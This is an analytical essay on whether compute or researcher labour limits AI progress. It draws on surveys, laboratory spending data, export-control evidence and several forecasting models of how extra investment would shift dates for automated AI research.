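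Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed American AI researchers in mid-2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Among respondents, 90% said specialised knowledge, talent or skills were very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data.

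One question came close to asking what the binding constraint was. If the budget of their current project doubled, 52% of respondents would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, about a fifth would first buy compute, and a similar share would first collect or clean data. Still, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years because they had too little compute.

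These answers mostly describe university research. Two thirds of those who completed the survey were academics, and only 84 worked at companies with more than 500 employees. Fewer than 2% of the roughly 31,000 people on the survey's list answered.

In AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita suggest that academics with little compute had already moved into topics that didn't need much. One respondent chose projects that a lack of compute wouldn't block, and said there were several lifetimes' worth of them. The survey couldn't count the projects that people never considered because they were out of reach. The respondents who used the most compute, who are also the most like researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic, were the most worried about not having enough.

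Frontier research has also outgrown the survey's compute scale. The top category for a respondent's most compute-intensive project was more than 500,000 chip-hours, or over $1 million at $2 per chip-hour. Epoch AI's low estimates for the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 are 40,000 chips and 90 days, or about 86 million chip-hours. And laboratories can now use coding agents for some of the programming that respondents wanted to hire people to do.

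### Thirty copies of every employee

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times faster than a person, for 900 times as much research labour. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have enough extra chips to run the copies.

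Most of the five said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute, so extra labour wouldn't produce an enormous speed-up. Their estimates varied a lot.

| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Overall progress | Speed-up of experiments if they had no bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 10 years' worth in 4–5 years | 1.3 times |
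| 2 | 2–10 times | 5 years' worth in 18 months | 1.5–2 times |
| 3 | 8–11 times, perhaps far more | 60 years' worth in 3 years | 2–5 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 years' worth in 3–4 years | 2–5 times |
| 5 | No estimate | 10 years' worth in 1–2 years | 1.05 times |

Forethought puts the overall speed-up from a 900-fold increase in labour at between 2 and 20 times, which implies an average elasticity of only 0.1 to 0.44. If the elasticity were the same for smaller increases, four times the labour would speed up progress by between 15% and 84%. The gain from a fourfold increase would probably be larger than this, because compute would limit progress more as labour grew.

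Much of the disagreement was about how much more the copies could learn from the same chips. Estimates of the gain from dividing people and chips better between projects ranged from 5% to 100-fold. One view was that companies already use their chips very efficiently, especially in large experiments. But one researcher thought companies lose a lot because executives can't keep up with what everyone is doing and some teams do work of doubtful value.

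Small experiments would gain the most from extra labour, since writing the code is usually their slowest part. But one researcher warned that some methods work only in larger models.

The five interviewees came from the interviewers' professional contacts, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. The scenario is also a poor guide to what is scarce today, because a 900-fold increase in labour could make compute the bottleneck even if compute is plentiful now.

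### Ideas, judgement and validation

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former employees of frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked at other companies or nonprofits.

Participants in 16 interviews mentioned something that could limit progress towards automated AI research. Compute came up in 11 and data in five. Some participants thought companies would overcome the shortage of compute by building more, while others saw physical limits. These counts only show what came up in conversation, so the 14 people who didn't mention compute may still think it matters.

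One researcher at a frontier company said human time was a major constraint on current progress, but expected that constraint to disappear once models could judge their own answers well enough to improve without people.

Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Many thought AI lacked creativity. Two said the real difficulty was validation, because a model can easily produce many ideas but can't easily tell which are good. A PhD student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart. The student thought models tend to learn what is typical instead of what is exceptional.

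A more optimistic professor described automated AI research as an enormous search through the choices that affect a model's performance, and saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, given enough compute and effort.

Shortages of judgement and compute can be partly the same problem. The most reliable way to find out whether an idea works is to test it, at large scale if necessary, so a laboratory that chooses ideas badly needs more chips. Money for chips will buy progress fairly directly if the professor is right, but if the student is right, many of those chips will be used to test mediocre ideas, and agents that generate more ideas will mostly add to the number waiting to be tested.

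Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers have seen more of the recent progress firsthand. But people who believe in fast progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have an incentive to impress investors.

### How laboratories divide their money

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The other 90% went to experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

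Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, which had to disclose their finances when they listed in Hong Kong. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of computation than of spending, because they tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

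Spending on compute is harder to compare with spending on people. TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI’s Wild Financial Position* reports that OpenAI projected $700 million of salaries for 2024. Other press reports put its research compute at $1 billion, which makes salaries look almost as large. But OpenAI was spreading the cost of research compute over several years, and Epoch assumes the actual cost in 2024 was $2 billion. Another $3 billion went to what OpenAI called training compute. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates the two categories, so Epoch adds them together.

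The table compares this total with Epoch AI's figures for three other companies.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Staff | Compute per dollar of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $0.7 billion (salaries only) | $7.1 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | At most $2.9 billion | At least $1.4 |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | $3.0 |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | $2.5 |

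(Staff costs cover all employees, not only researchers. Anthropic's figure also includes costs unrelated to staff.)

OpenAI's ratio is probably too high because the salary figure excludes stock awards, a large part of its employees' pay. Its audited figures for 2025 show about $19 billion of R&D spending, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). TechSpot reports that $10.6 billion of that went to Microsoft, one of OpenAI's main suppliers of compute. If most of that payment was for compute, compute was still more than half of the R&D budget.

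### What a spending share shows

Suppose a laboratory buys chips and hires people until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of research. On the 2024 figures, 1% more compute would have cost OpenAI about $50 million, and 1% more staff about $7 million. The extra compute must then have added about seven times as much research as the extra staff. In general,

$$\frac{\text{elasticity for compute}}{\text{elasticity for staff}} = \frac{\text{spending on compute}}{\text{spending on staff}}$$

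A large spending share is therefore evidence that compute contributes a lot to research, but not that the next dollar should go to compute. If the laboratory has divided its budget optimally, the next dollar contributes equally to research on either input, and neither is a binding constraint.

An input becomes a binding constraint when something, such as a chip shortage, stops the laboratory from buying more of it. A company that wants $3 billion of chips but can get only $1 billion reports $1 billion of spending, so its accounts make compute look less important than it is. Some binding constraints barely appear in the accounts. When human code review became the slow step at Anthropic, the reviewers' time was presumably a tiny part of the company's costs.

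The accounts are also an outdated guide to what a laboratory wants. Companies often sign data-centre contracts years in advance, so this year's spending partly reflects what managers expected to need when they signed.

The result also depends on which spending figures are used. Compute makes up 59% of OpenAI's combined spending on compute and salaries in 2024 if research compute is put at $1 billion, and 88% if it is put at $5 billion. In the production function with σ = 0.83, the higher share cuts the most that unlimited labour could achieve from 14 times the present research effort to about twice. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of developing models, which falls between the salary shares of 41% and 12% implied by these figures.

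OpenAI used 90% of its compute to find out what to train and the rest for final training runs. It can change that split from one model to the next. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more to develop GPT-5 overall.

### Companies with too few chips

Chinese AI companies offer something closer to an experiment, because American export controls limit how many advanced chips they can buy regardless of how good their researchers are. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

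If compute were all that mattered, these companies should be far behind, but they have followed the leaders fairly closely. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with perhaps a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1, the first model of this kind, and released it within months. (The figure for o1 is a rough guess.)

But DeepSeek already knew that such a model was possible. Followers can also train their models on the answers of a stronger one, a technique often called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, another Chinese company, of doing this with Claude. Epoch guesses that distillation can make up for a several-fold shortage of compute, though probably not a tenfold one. Close followers are therefore evidence that reproducing a known result takes little compute, but much weaker evidence about how much compute is needed to find a new one.

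Copying hasn't removed the need for experiments. MiniMax still used 77% of its R&D compute outside its final training runs, and Z.ai used 88%.

Epoch tentatively suggests that Chinese models have stayed a fairly constant distance behind American ones because the compute gap has also stayed about the same. A constant delay in copying would produce the same pattern. If reproducing a leading model takes six months, the follower will stay about six months behind whether it has half or a tenth of the leader's chips, as long as it has enough to make the copy.

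Developing new methods is a better test of research ability than copying existing ones. Epoch notes that Google developed the Transformer and OpenAI the first reasoning models, and that both have a lot of compute. But they probably also had the best researchers, so these examples don't isolate the effect of compute. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. DeepSeek has produced important methods of its own, including one that reduces the memory a model needs while running and a way to train by trial and error that takes less compute. A shortage of chips may have pushed its researchers to look for such savings.

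Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said that the gap may be widening, but Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) reports that Zhipu's latest model closed the gap with the top American ones. The same article says that DeepSeek hopes to at least double the size of every department. Hiring may be the best remaining use of a company's money when it can't buy enough chips, so this plan doesn't show that DeepSeek needs people more than chips.

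### Companies that gained compute quickly

xAI is the clearest case of a company that got a lot of compute in a short time. It used a record amount to train Grok 3, but Epoch thinks that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. According to Epoch AI, xAI's parent company, SpaceX, now rents out data centre capacity to Google as well as to Anthropic.

This suggests that xAI lacked something else, such as research methods, experienced staff or customers. The rental deals also suggest that the chips were worth more to Anthropic than to xAI. But Anthropic was short of capacity to serve paying customers, so the price it pays doesn't measure what the chips are worth for research.

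Anthropic has progressed quickly with less compute than its main rival, OpenAI. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* quotes an OpenAI memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". OpenAI put its own capacity at 1.9 GW in 2025 and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4 GW, though it had an obvious reason to tell investors that its lead in chips would be decisive. Faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, although more chips might have increased it.

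According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, so researchers could look for a further acceleration as the new chips arrive. They would have difficulty attributing any acceleration to the chips, because Anthropic's research agents are improving at the same time.

A public programme could run a cleaner test. The United States has been planning a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics access to compute. If it chose among equally good applications by lottery, economists could compare the winners with the losers, much as they have done with medical research grants. The result would apply to university research, where an extra hundred chips can change what a team can attempt, but it would be weak evidence about a company that has hundreds of thousands.

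### Sciences that need physical experiments

In most laboratory sciences, researchers have to wait for instruments, samples and physical measurements, and extra compute does little to shorten the wait. King describes Eve, a robot scientist that came after Adam and looked for promising drug compounds. Like Adam, Eve chose each experiment based on the results so far, and it became a model for what researchers now call self-driving laboratories.

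If each round of experiments takes two days in the laboratory and one hour on a computer, unlimited compute would shorten the round by only about 2%. Better predictions could reduce the number of rounds, which may save much more time, but each remaining round would still take two days in the laboratory. Extra robots would allow more experiments at once without making any of them faster.

AI can predict protein structures much faster than laboratories can check them. The database for AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind model, contains predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Checking one experimentally takes a purified sample and time on an expensive instrument, and researchers often have to repeat measurements because they are noisy.

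One researcher Forethought interviewed made a similar point about robotics and fusion reactor control, where data from the physical world would arrive extremely slowly compared with how fast AI researchers work. The researcher thought the best use of abundant AI labour might be to design laboratories that return results faster.

Much of the money for autonomous biology would have to go to robots and instruments, whereas a computer can check a formal mathematical proof without any physical experiment. AI research is closer to mathematics than to biology in this respect, although its largest tests can take months.

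### Largest cost, greatest wish and binding constraint

People often conflate three claims: that compute is the largest cost of AI research, that it is what researchers want most, and that it is the binding constraint.

The claim about cost has the best support. Compute is probably the largest R&D expense at all four companies in the table, though stock awards make its lead over other R&D expenses at OpenAI smaller than it looks.

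What researchers want depends on who they are. In the CSET survey, only about a fifth of respondents would have spent extra money on compute first. When Gelles and colleagues asked what the government should provide, 325 respondents chose grants and 268 chose compute. A researcher who can buy compute with a grant has good reason to prefer the grant, even if they most need compute. Neither interview study asked frontier researchers how they would spend a larger budget.

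Whether compute is the binding constraint depends on what one more dollar would achieve, which can't be determined from what laboratories spend or what researchers say they want. Compute is still the most likely constraint at the leading laboratories, because chips are in short supply and researchers there run so many experiments. But experienced researchers are also scarce, and companies with more chips than Anthropic have not consistently made faster progress.

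A funder could learn more by offering a laboratory a choice between cash and chips with the same market value. A laboratory that can buy all the chips it wants at that price has no reason to prefer the chips, since it could buy them with the cash. If a laboratory would give up $120 million in cash for $100 million worth of chips delivered now, it is short of compute, although it may want the chips for its customers rather than for research.

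## Forecasts that turn investment into dates

Forecasting models combine the steps from money to a date in a single calculation. Most assume a path for compute, then calculate how fast research would go and when AI would pass some threshold. To find the time saved by extra money, a forecaster has to run the same model twice, once on the baseline path and once with more compute. Most of the forecasts below report only the baseline run, so the second result has to come from their equations or from comparisons made for other reasons.

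### Davidson's model and GATE

Tom Davidson's 2023 model is now mostly of historical interest, but later models borrow a lot from it. It starts by using the computing power of the human brain to guess how much compute it would take to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do almost everything people can. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) summarises it, Davidson then divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute (training compute times algorithmic efficiency) AI would need to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them. In the model, as AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up, algorithms improve, and effective compute grows faster.

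The model predicted AGI in 2040 with Davidson's own settings. Newer data moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s, because compute and algorithms both improved faster than he expected. This shift of about a decade isn't an estimate of how much time funding saves, since the update changed both inputs together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that nobody has systematically replicated the model or tried to break it.

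*GATE* uses a similar chain from compute to automation, but it calculates investment instead of taking it as an input. In the model, an imaginary planner decides how much the world spends on chips, research and ordinary capital to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. With median settings, GATE predicts AGI in 2034. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* reports an early finding that investment in compute may exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times its level at the time. Worldwide AI capital spending in 2026 was still a little under 1% of world GDP.

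That finding concerns how much investment would be worthwhile, not how far the date would move if the world invested more. GATE has an optional setting in which the planner ignores some of the benefits of research and so invests too little. Comparing the dates with this setting on and off would show how much underinvestment delays them.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replaced the comparison with the brain with the trend in METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The forecasters guess what horizon an AI would need to do all of a company's coding, and extrapolate the trend to that point. They call such an AI an Automated Coder. They then adjust the trend for changes in the growth of compute and staff, for AI's own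 help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

After the Automated Coder, the model tracks "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. This stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which can do all AI research without people. That is close to an autonomous AI research system, whereas an Automated Coder could still depend on people to decide what to build.

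The nearest thing to a figure for investment comes from a comparison with the group's previous model. The old model predicted a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to the Automated Coder, in January 2027. The new one predicts it in December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the five-year difference into four parts:

- About two years come from a smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding.
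- About one year comes from slower expected growth in the leading company's compute and staff.
- About one year comes from counting experimental compute as an input, which the old model left out.
- About one year comes from other parameter changes, mostly to the time-horizon trend.

The second part is a real effect of investment, but it combines chips with people, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. The third reflects a change in the forecasting model rather than in investment. It suggests that forecasters who leave out experimental compute will expect autonomous research too early.

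The dates are extremely uncertain. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a single parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The time saved by extra money is less uncertain, because the baseline run and the run with more money would use the same value of that parameter. A model can therefore be wrong by ten years about a date and still be roughly right about how much sooner it would come with more compute.

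### METR's simpler version

Thomas Kwa of METR reduced the AI Futures Project's 33 parameters to eight. With the exponents relabelled to avoid a clash with earlier notation, his main equation is

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{a} C^{z}\, S^{1-\beta}$$

S is algorithmic efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so once AI does half of all tasks, each remaining one gets twice as many people. The share f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute, C × S, grows. In this model f never reaches 100%, and Kwa reports when it reaches 99%.

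He assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, about twofold in 2030 and more slowly after that. He also assumes that staff double every year until 2029 and then grow by 10% a year. His median prediction for 99% automation is 2032. The prediction depends most on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much more capable AI must become to take over the next group of tasks.

METR does not report a run with a different path for compute, but the equations are simple enough to try one. With each parameter near the middle of Kwa's range, AI reaches 99% automation in early 2033. Quadrupling compute from January 2026 onwards moves that date to early 2031, almost two years sooner. Quadrupling the number of human researchers instead saves only about four months.

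Compute does so much better partly because it has two effects in this model. It allows more experiments, and it makes the best AI system larger, which lets that system take over more tasks. Kwa also assumes that labour contributes only 12–35% of the combined returns to labour and compute. A reader who thinks experienced researchers are the main shortage would reject that assumption, and therefore most of the difference between two years and four months.

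The two-year saving also depends on compute growth slowing down. In Kwa's model, baseline compute takes about two years to quadruple in the early 2030s, so a fourfold budget can put a company at most about two years ahead. If compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, a fourfold budget would save at most about 17 months.

### What a compute slowdown would cost

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that growth in AI time horizon depends on growth in compute. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's compute for research and training grew exponentially at nearly the same rate.

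They argue that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, so it rises with both training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency follows the Jones equation with experimental compute as the only input, so its growth rate eventually settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If experiments and training runs keep the same shares of total compute, the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency are both proportional to the growth rate of total compute. Halving the growth rate of total compute then halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

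This also requires every tenfold increase in effective compute to multiply the horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose members differ in size but share nearly the same algorithms. The relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic axes over about four orders of magnitude of training compute. They estimate that ten times the training compute, with the same algorithms, makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. They don't treat the result as decisive, because most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models.

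For future compute they used OpenAI's own spending projections from 2025, which imply that growth slows from about 2028. They compared this path with a continuation of the old trend:

- AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.
- AI that completes one-month tasks 80% of the time arrives seven years later than on the old trend.

The delay is longer for harder goals because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If the flattening in the test is real, the delays are longer still. In a version that allows for it, AI that completes one-week tasks with a 50% success rate is delayed by seven years instead of two.

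The calendar dates may already be too late, since *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites doubling times of four to seven months. Faster doubling would bring the goals forward. It would also shorten the delays, because more of the progress would happen before the slowdown.

The forecast's biggest weakness is its assumption that labour doesn't matter, which rules out the possibility that AIs doing research could keep progress going with existing chips. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. Halving compute growth would then slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that version doesn't let AI labour grow as AI improves, the change that would most weaken the forecast.

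### When a delay can be read backwards

In this model, slower compute growth causes a four-year delay, so a company that expects its compute growth to slow would save four years by finding the money to stay on the old trend. This doesn't mean that raising compute above the old trend would also save four years.

The same proportional increase in compute saves more time when compute is growing slowly. Suppose a company's compute grows 3.3-fold a year until the start of 2028 and 1.5-fold a year after that, and a goal needs six times the compute it has at the start of 2028. Reaching the goal would take 4.4 years from then, compared with 1.5 years on the old trend. To meet the earlier date, the company needs about 3.3 times the compute it would otherwise have by the middle of 2029, which saves 2.9 years. If its compute had kept growing at the old rate, the same 3.3-fold increase would have saved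 one year.

A slowdown in compute growth adds more time than a speedup by the same factor saves. If a goal is four years away and progress is proportional to compute growth, halving the growth rate delays it by four years, but doubling the rate brings it forward by only two.

There are also practical reasons why adding compute may help less than removing it hurts. A company can cancel a chip order much faster than it can get new chips, and extra chips need people to use them. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 0.5 and both inputs have equal weight, cutting experimental compute to a quarter slows research 2.5-fold, while quadrupling it speeds research up only 1.6-fold. Whitfill and colleagues' model has no such limit, so it will overstate the value of extra chips at a company that is already short of researchers.

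### How strong the feedback has to be

Before AI can do research alone, it can already help people build the system that will. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this help would be enough to keep progress accelerating with no growth in staff or compute. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

$$\frac{\text{growth of algorithmic efficiency}}{\text{growth of research effort}} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

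The first quantity, the ratio λ/β, is 1 because they assume that both have tripled every year. The last, ε<sub>C,A</sub>, measures how much AI capabilities rise as algorithms improve. They put it at about 6.5, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle one, ε<sub>R,C</sub>, is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index, and it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

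The actual gain, about 9% on their fourfold productivity figure, gives a product of a little under 0.6. Feedback of this strength can't keep progress accelerating by itself, but in the Jones model it would eventually make algorithmic efficiency grow more than twice as fast as it would without feedback, for the same growth in people and chips.

The gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty in both numbers. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, as a later Epoch AI estimate suggests, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. If research effort has been growing sixfold a year because companies run many more agents, the threshold rises to about 25%. If AI has only doubled productivity, the gain is about 4% per point rather than 9%. The fourfold figure also describes engineers' work, and labour is only one input to research, so 9% is probably too high. On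 balance, the calculation weakly supports their conclusion that progress isn't yet self-sustaining.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* splits the feedback differently, into how many research tasks AI can do and how much work it gets from each chip, and finds that both must improve fast enough. The tasks left to humans hold research back if AI only becomes more efficient, while a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more work if AI only learns new tasks. The estimated return is 3.45 for tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Anything above 1 is enough, but the 95% interval for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52.

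With compute and human staff held fixed, progress became self-sustaining in 49% of the model's simulations. That percentage mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving. Progress became self-sustaining in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, and limits on either could stop the acceleration.

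The AI Futures Project modeled whether, once AI does all the research, better research taste alone could make each doubling of AI's contribution to research faster than the last. This happened in 38% of its simulations, but with median settings, each doubling took about 20% longer than the one before.

Forethought has also modelled how fast AI could progress, with compute held fixed, once AI systems have automated AI research. These simulations can help judge how much a few months' lead might be worth. Because they start after AI research has been automated, they can't show how much sooner a company could automate it with extra money.

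### What feedback does to an early investment

Feedback can make an early investment much more valuable. How much depends on why research is speeding up.

In the first row of the table, a company's research inputs grow 3.3-fold a year and there is no feedback. The second row has the same inputs, but better AI also speeds up research, which brings the goal from five years away to three. In the third row, inputs stay constant and all the acceleration comes from feedback. The first and third rows have exactly the same baseline pace of research, which nearly doubles every year. All three rows use a λ of 0.5, so quadrupling the budget doubles the pace at any given level of technology.

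| What speeds up research | Baseline wait | Saved by a fourfold budget in the first year only | Saved by a fourfold budget throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing inputs | 5 years | Less than 1 month | 13 months |
| Growing inputs and feedback | 3 years | 3 months | 11 months |
| Feedback alone | 5 years | 12 months | 30 months |

The first row is the growing-inputs example from earlier. With feedback alone, the company ends its first year with the technology it would otherwise have had after two years. Its pace depends only on its technology, so it stays exactly one year ahead until it reaches the goal.

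In the second row, feedback increases the time saved by the one-year investment, because the company reaches the goal before its baseline inputs have grown as large. But the permanent increase saves two months less with feedback, because it has only three years to work instead of five.

An outsider can't tell which row a company is in just from seeing its progress accelerate. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which is compatible with all three rows, but its guess that AI caused most of the acceleration suggests that Anthropic is in one of the lower two. If it is, estimates based only on growing inputs understate what early funding achieves.

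Shortages of other inputs would reduce the advantage of the early investment. A company with next year's algorithms but this year's chips may have to wait for next year's chips to use the algorithms fully. Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of model training until another part holds progress back. For instance, if the code that runs a model on its chips is already 50% efficient, AI can at most double its speed.

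An early investment may also increase later budgets, because it can produce better models, whose revenue pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' spending still comes largely from investors rather than revenue. For now, this effect probably depends more on whether better models attract investors than on how much revenue the models bring in.

### Two models of deliberate delay

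Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled how much later AI milestones would arrive if companies put less compute into research. His two papers cover the period from the first Automated Coder to the first AI that outperforms human experts in essentially every field. He uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that this period would last 18 months without any slowdown. He also assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research with the same compute goes ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start.

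Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace at a given level of capability, which is the same as setting λ to 0.5 with compute as the only input. He lists this relationship among the assumptions of an illustrative scenario and doesn't estimate it from data.

AI speeds up its own development in this model, but the formula for time saved is the same as with growing inputs and no feedback. At any given level of capability, AI multiplies the pace of development by the same factor whatever the budget, so the effect cancels once the baseline date is known. The formula would fail if that factor depended on the budget, for instance if AI researchers were useful only to companies with plenty of chips for experiments.

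In the scenario, halving the share of compute that goes to research delays the end of the period from 18 months to 22.1. More money brings the end forward. By Gan's equation, a company with four times the research compute would finish in 11.2 months, saving almost seven. If the exponent were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the company would save about five months, and at 0.8 about eight and a half.

The paper's main result is that three competing companies finish in 18 months, while a common rule chosen in their joint interest would extend that to 69 months. The difference comes from the risk of catastrophe, which the scenario sets at 75% at full speed. Each company gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger it creates. The 69-month figure depends heavily on the assumed exponent. By Gan's equation, the common rule would leave only about 0.06% of compute for capability research, roughly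 800 times less than in the race, and nobody has evidence that the square-root relationship holds over so wide a range.

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses the same equation for the pace of research to study a company that may fall at most 12 months behind its full-speed schedule. If the company does safety research for a year first, its compute quadruples in the meantime. It can then follow the original schedule a year late using an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for customers or more safety research.

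This result doesn't depend on the exponent. Conversely, following the same schedule a year earlier would take four times the share of compute. But a company that quadruples its research compute on the first day saves only seven months, not twelve, because it still has to make up the skipped year's research.

### The estimates compared

The table includes Berg and Ho's national-project estimate. The METR rows and the fourfold row for Gan come from applying each source's equations to budgets that source didn't report.

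| Source | Goal | Baseline | Change in investment | Time saved or lost | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho | Training run of 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP | Training compute grows fourfold a year | $244 billion a year, with US chips pooled | 15 months saved, or none with updated assumptions | When the last chips arrive |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Superhuman coder | Inputs in the group's earlier model | Slower growth in compute and staff | About 1 year lost | How far both inputs slow |
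| METR | AI does 99% of AI research tasks | Early 2033 | Fourfold compute from January 2026 | Almost 2 years saved | Compute growth slows to twofold by 2030 |
| METR | AI does 99% of AI research tasks | Early 2033 | Fourfold human research staff from January 2026 | About 4 months saved | Low returns to labour |
| Whitfill and colleagues | One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 2029 | Compute growth slows from about 2028 | 4 years lost | Labour is never the bottleneck |
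| Whitfill and colleagues | One-month tasks, 80% reliability | Old trend continues | Compute growth slows from about 2028 | 7 years lost | Labour is never the bottleneck |
| Gan | From Automated Coder to AI better than human experts | 18 months | Half the research compute | 4 months lost | Fourfold compute doubles the pace |
| Gan | From Automated Coder to AI better than human experts | 18 months | Fourfold research compute | 7 months saved | Fourfold compute doubles the pace |
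| Gan | From Automated Coder to AI better than human experts | 18 months | A year's pause, then a quarter of the usual research share | 12 months lost | Compute quadruples every year |

A fourfold increase in compute saves seven months in Gan's model and almost two years in Kwa's, mainly because the baselines differ. Gan's compute quadruples every year and his goal is only 18 months away, whereas Kwa's compute grows more slowly and has about seven years to make a difference. The delay in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast looks much larger because the slower path falls further behind the old trend every year.

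Only the estimates by Berg and Ho and by Whitfill and colleagues start from spending in dollars. The others start from compute or staff, and assume that the extra inputs are available on the first day or that their growth changes on schedule. If buying four times the chips takes two years and raises their price by a third, the budget has to rise more than fivefold, and some of the predicted time saving will be lost before the chips arrive.
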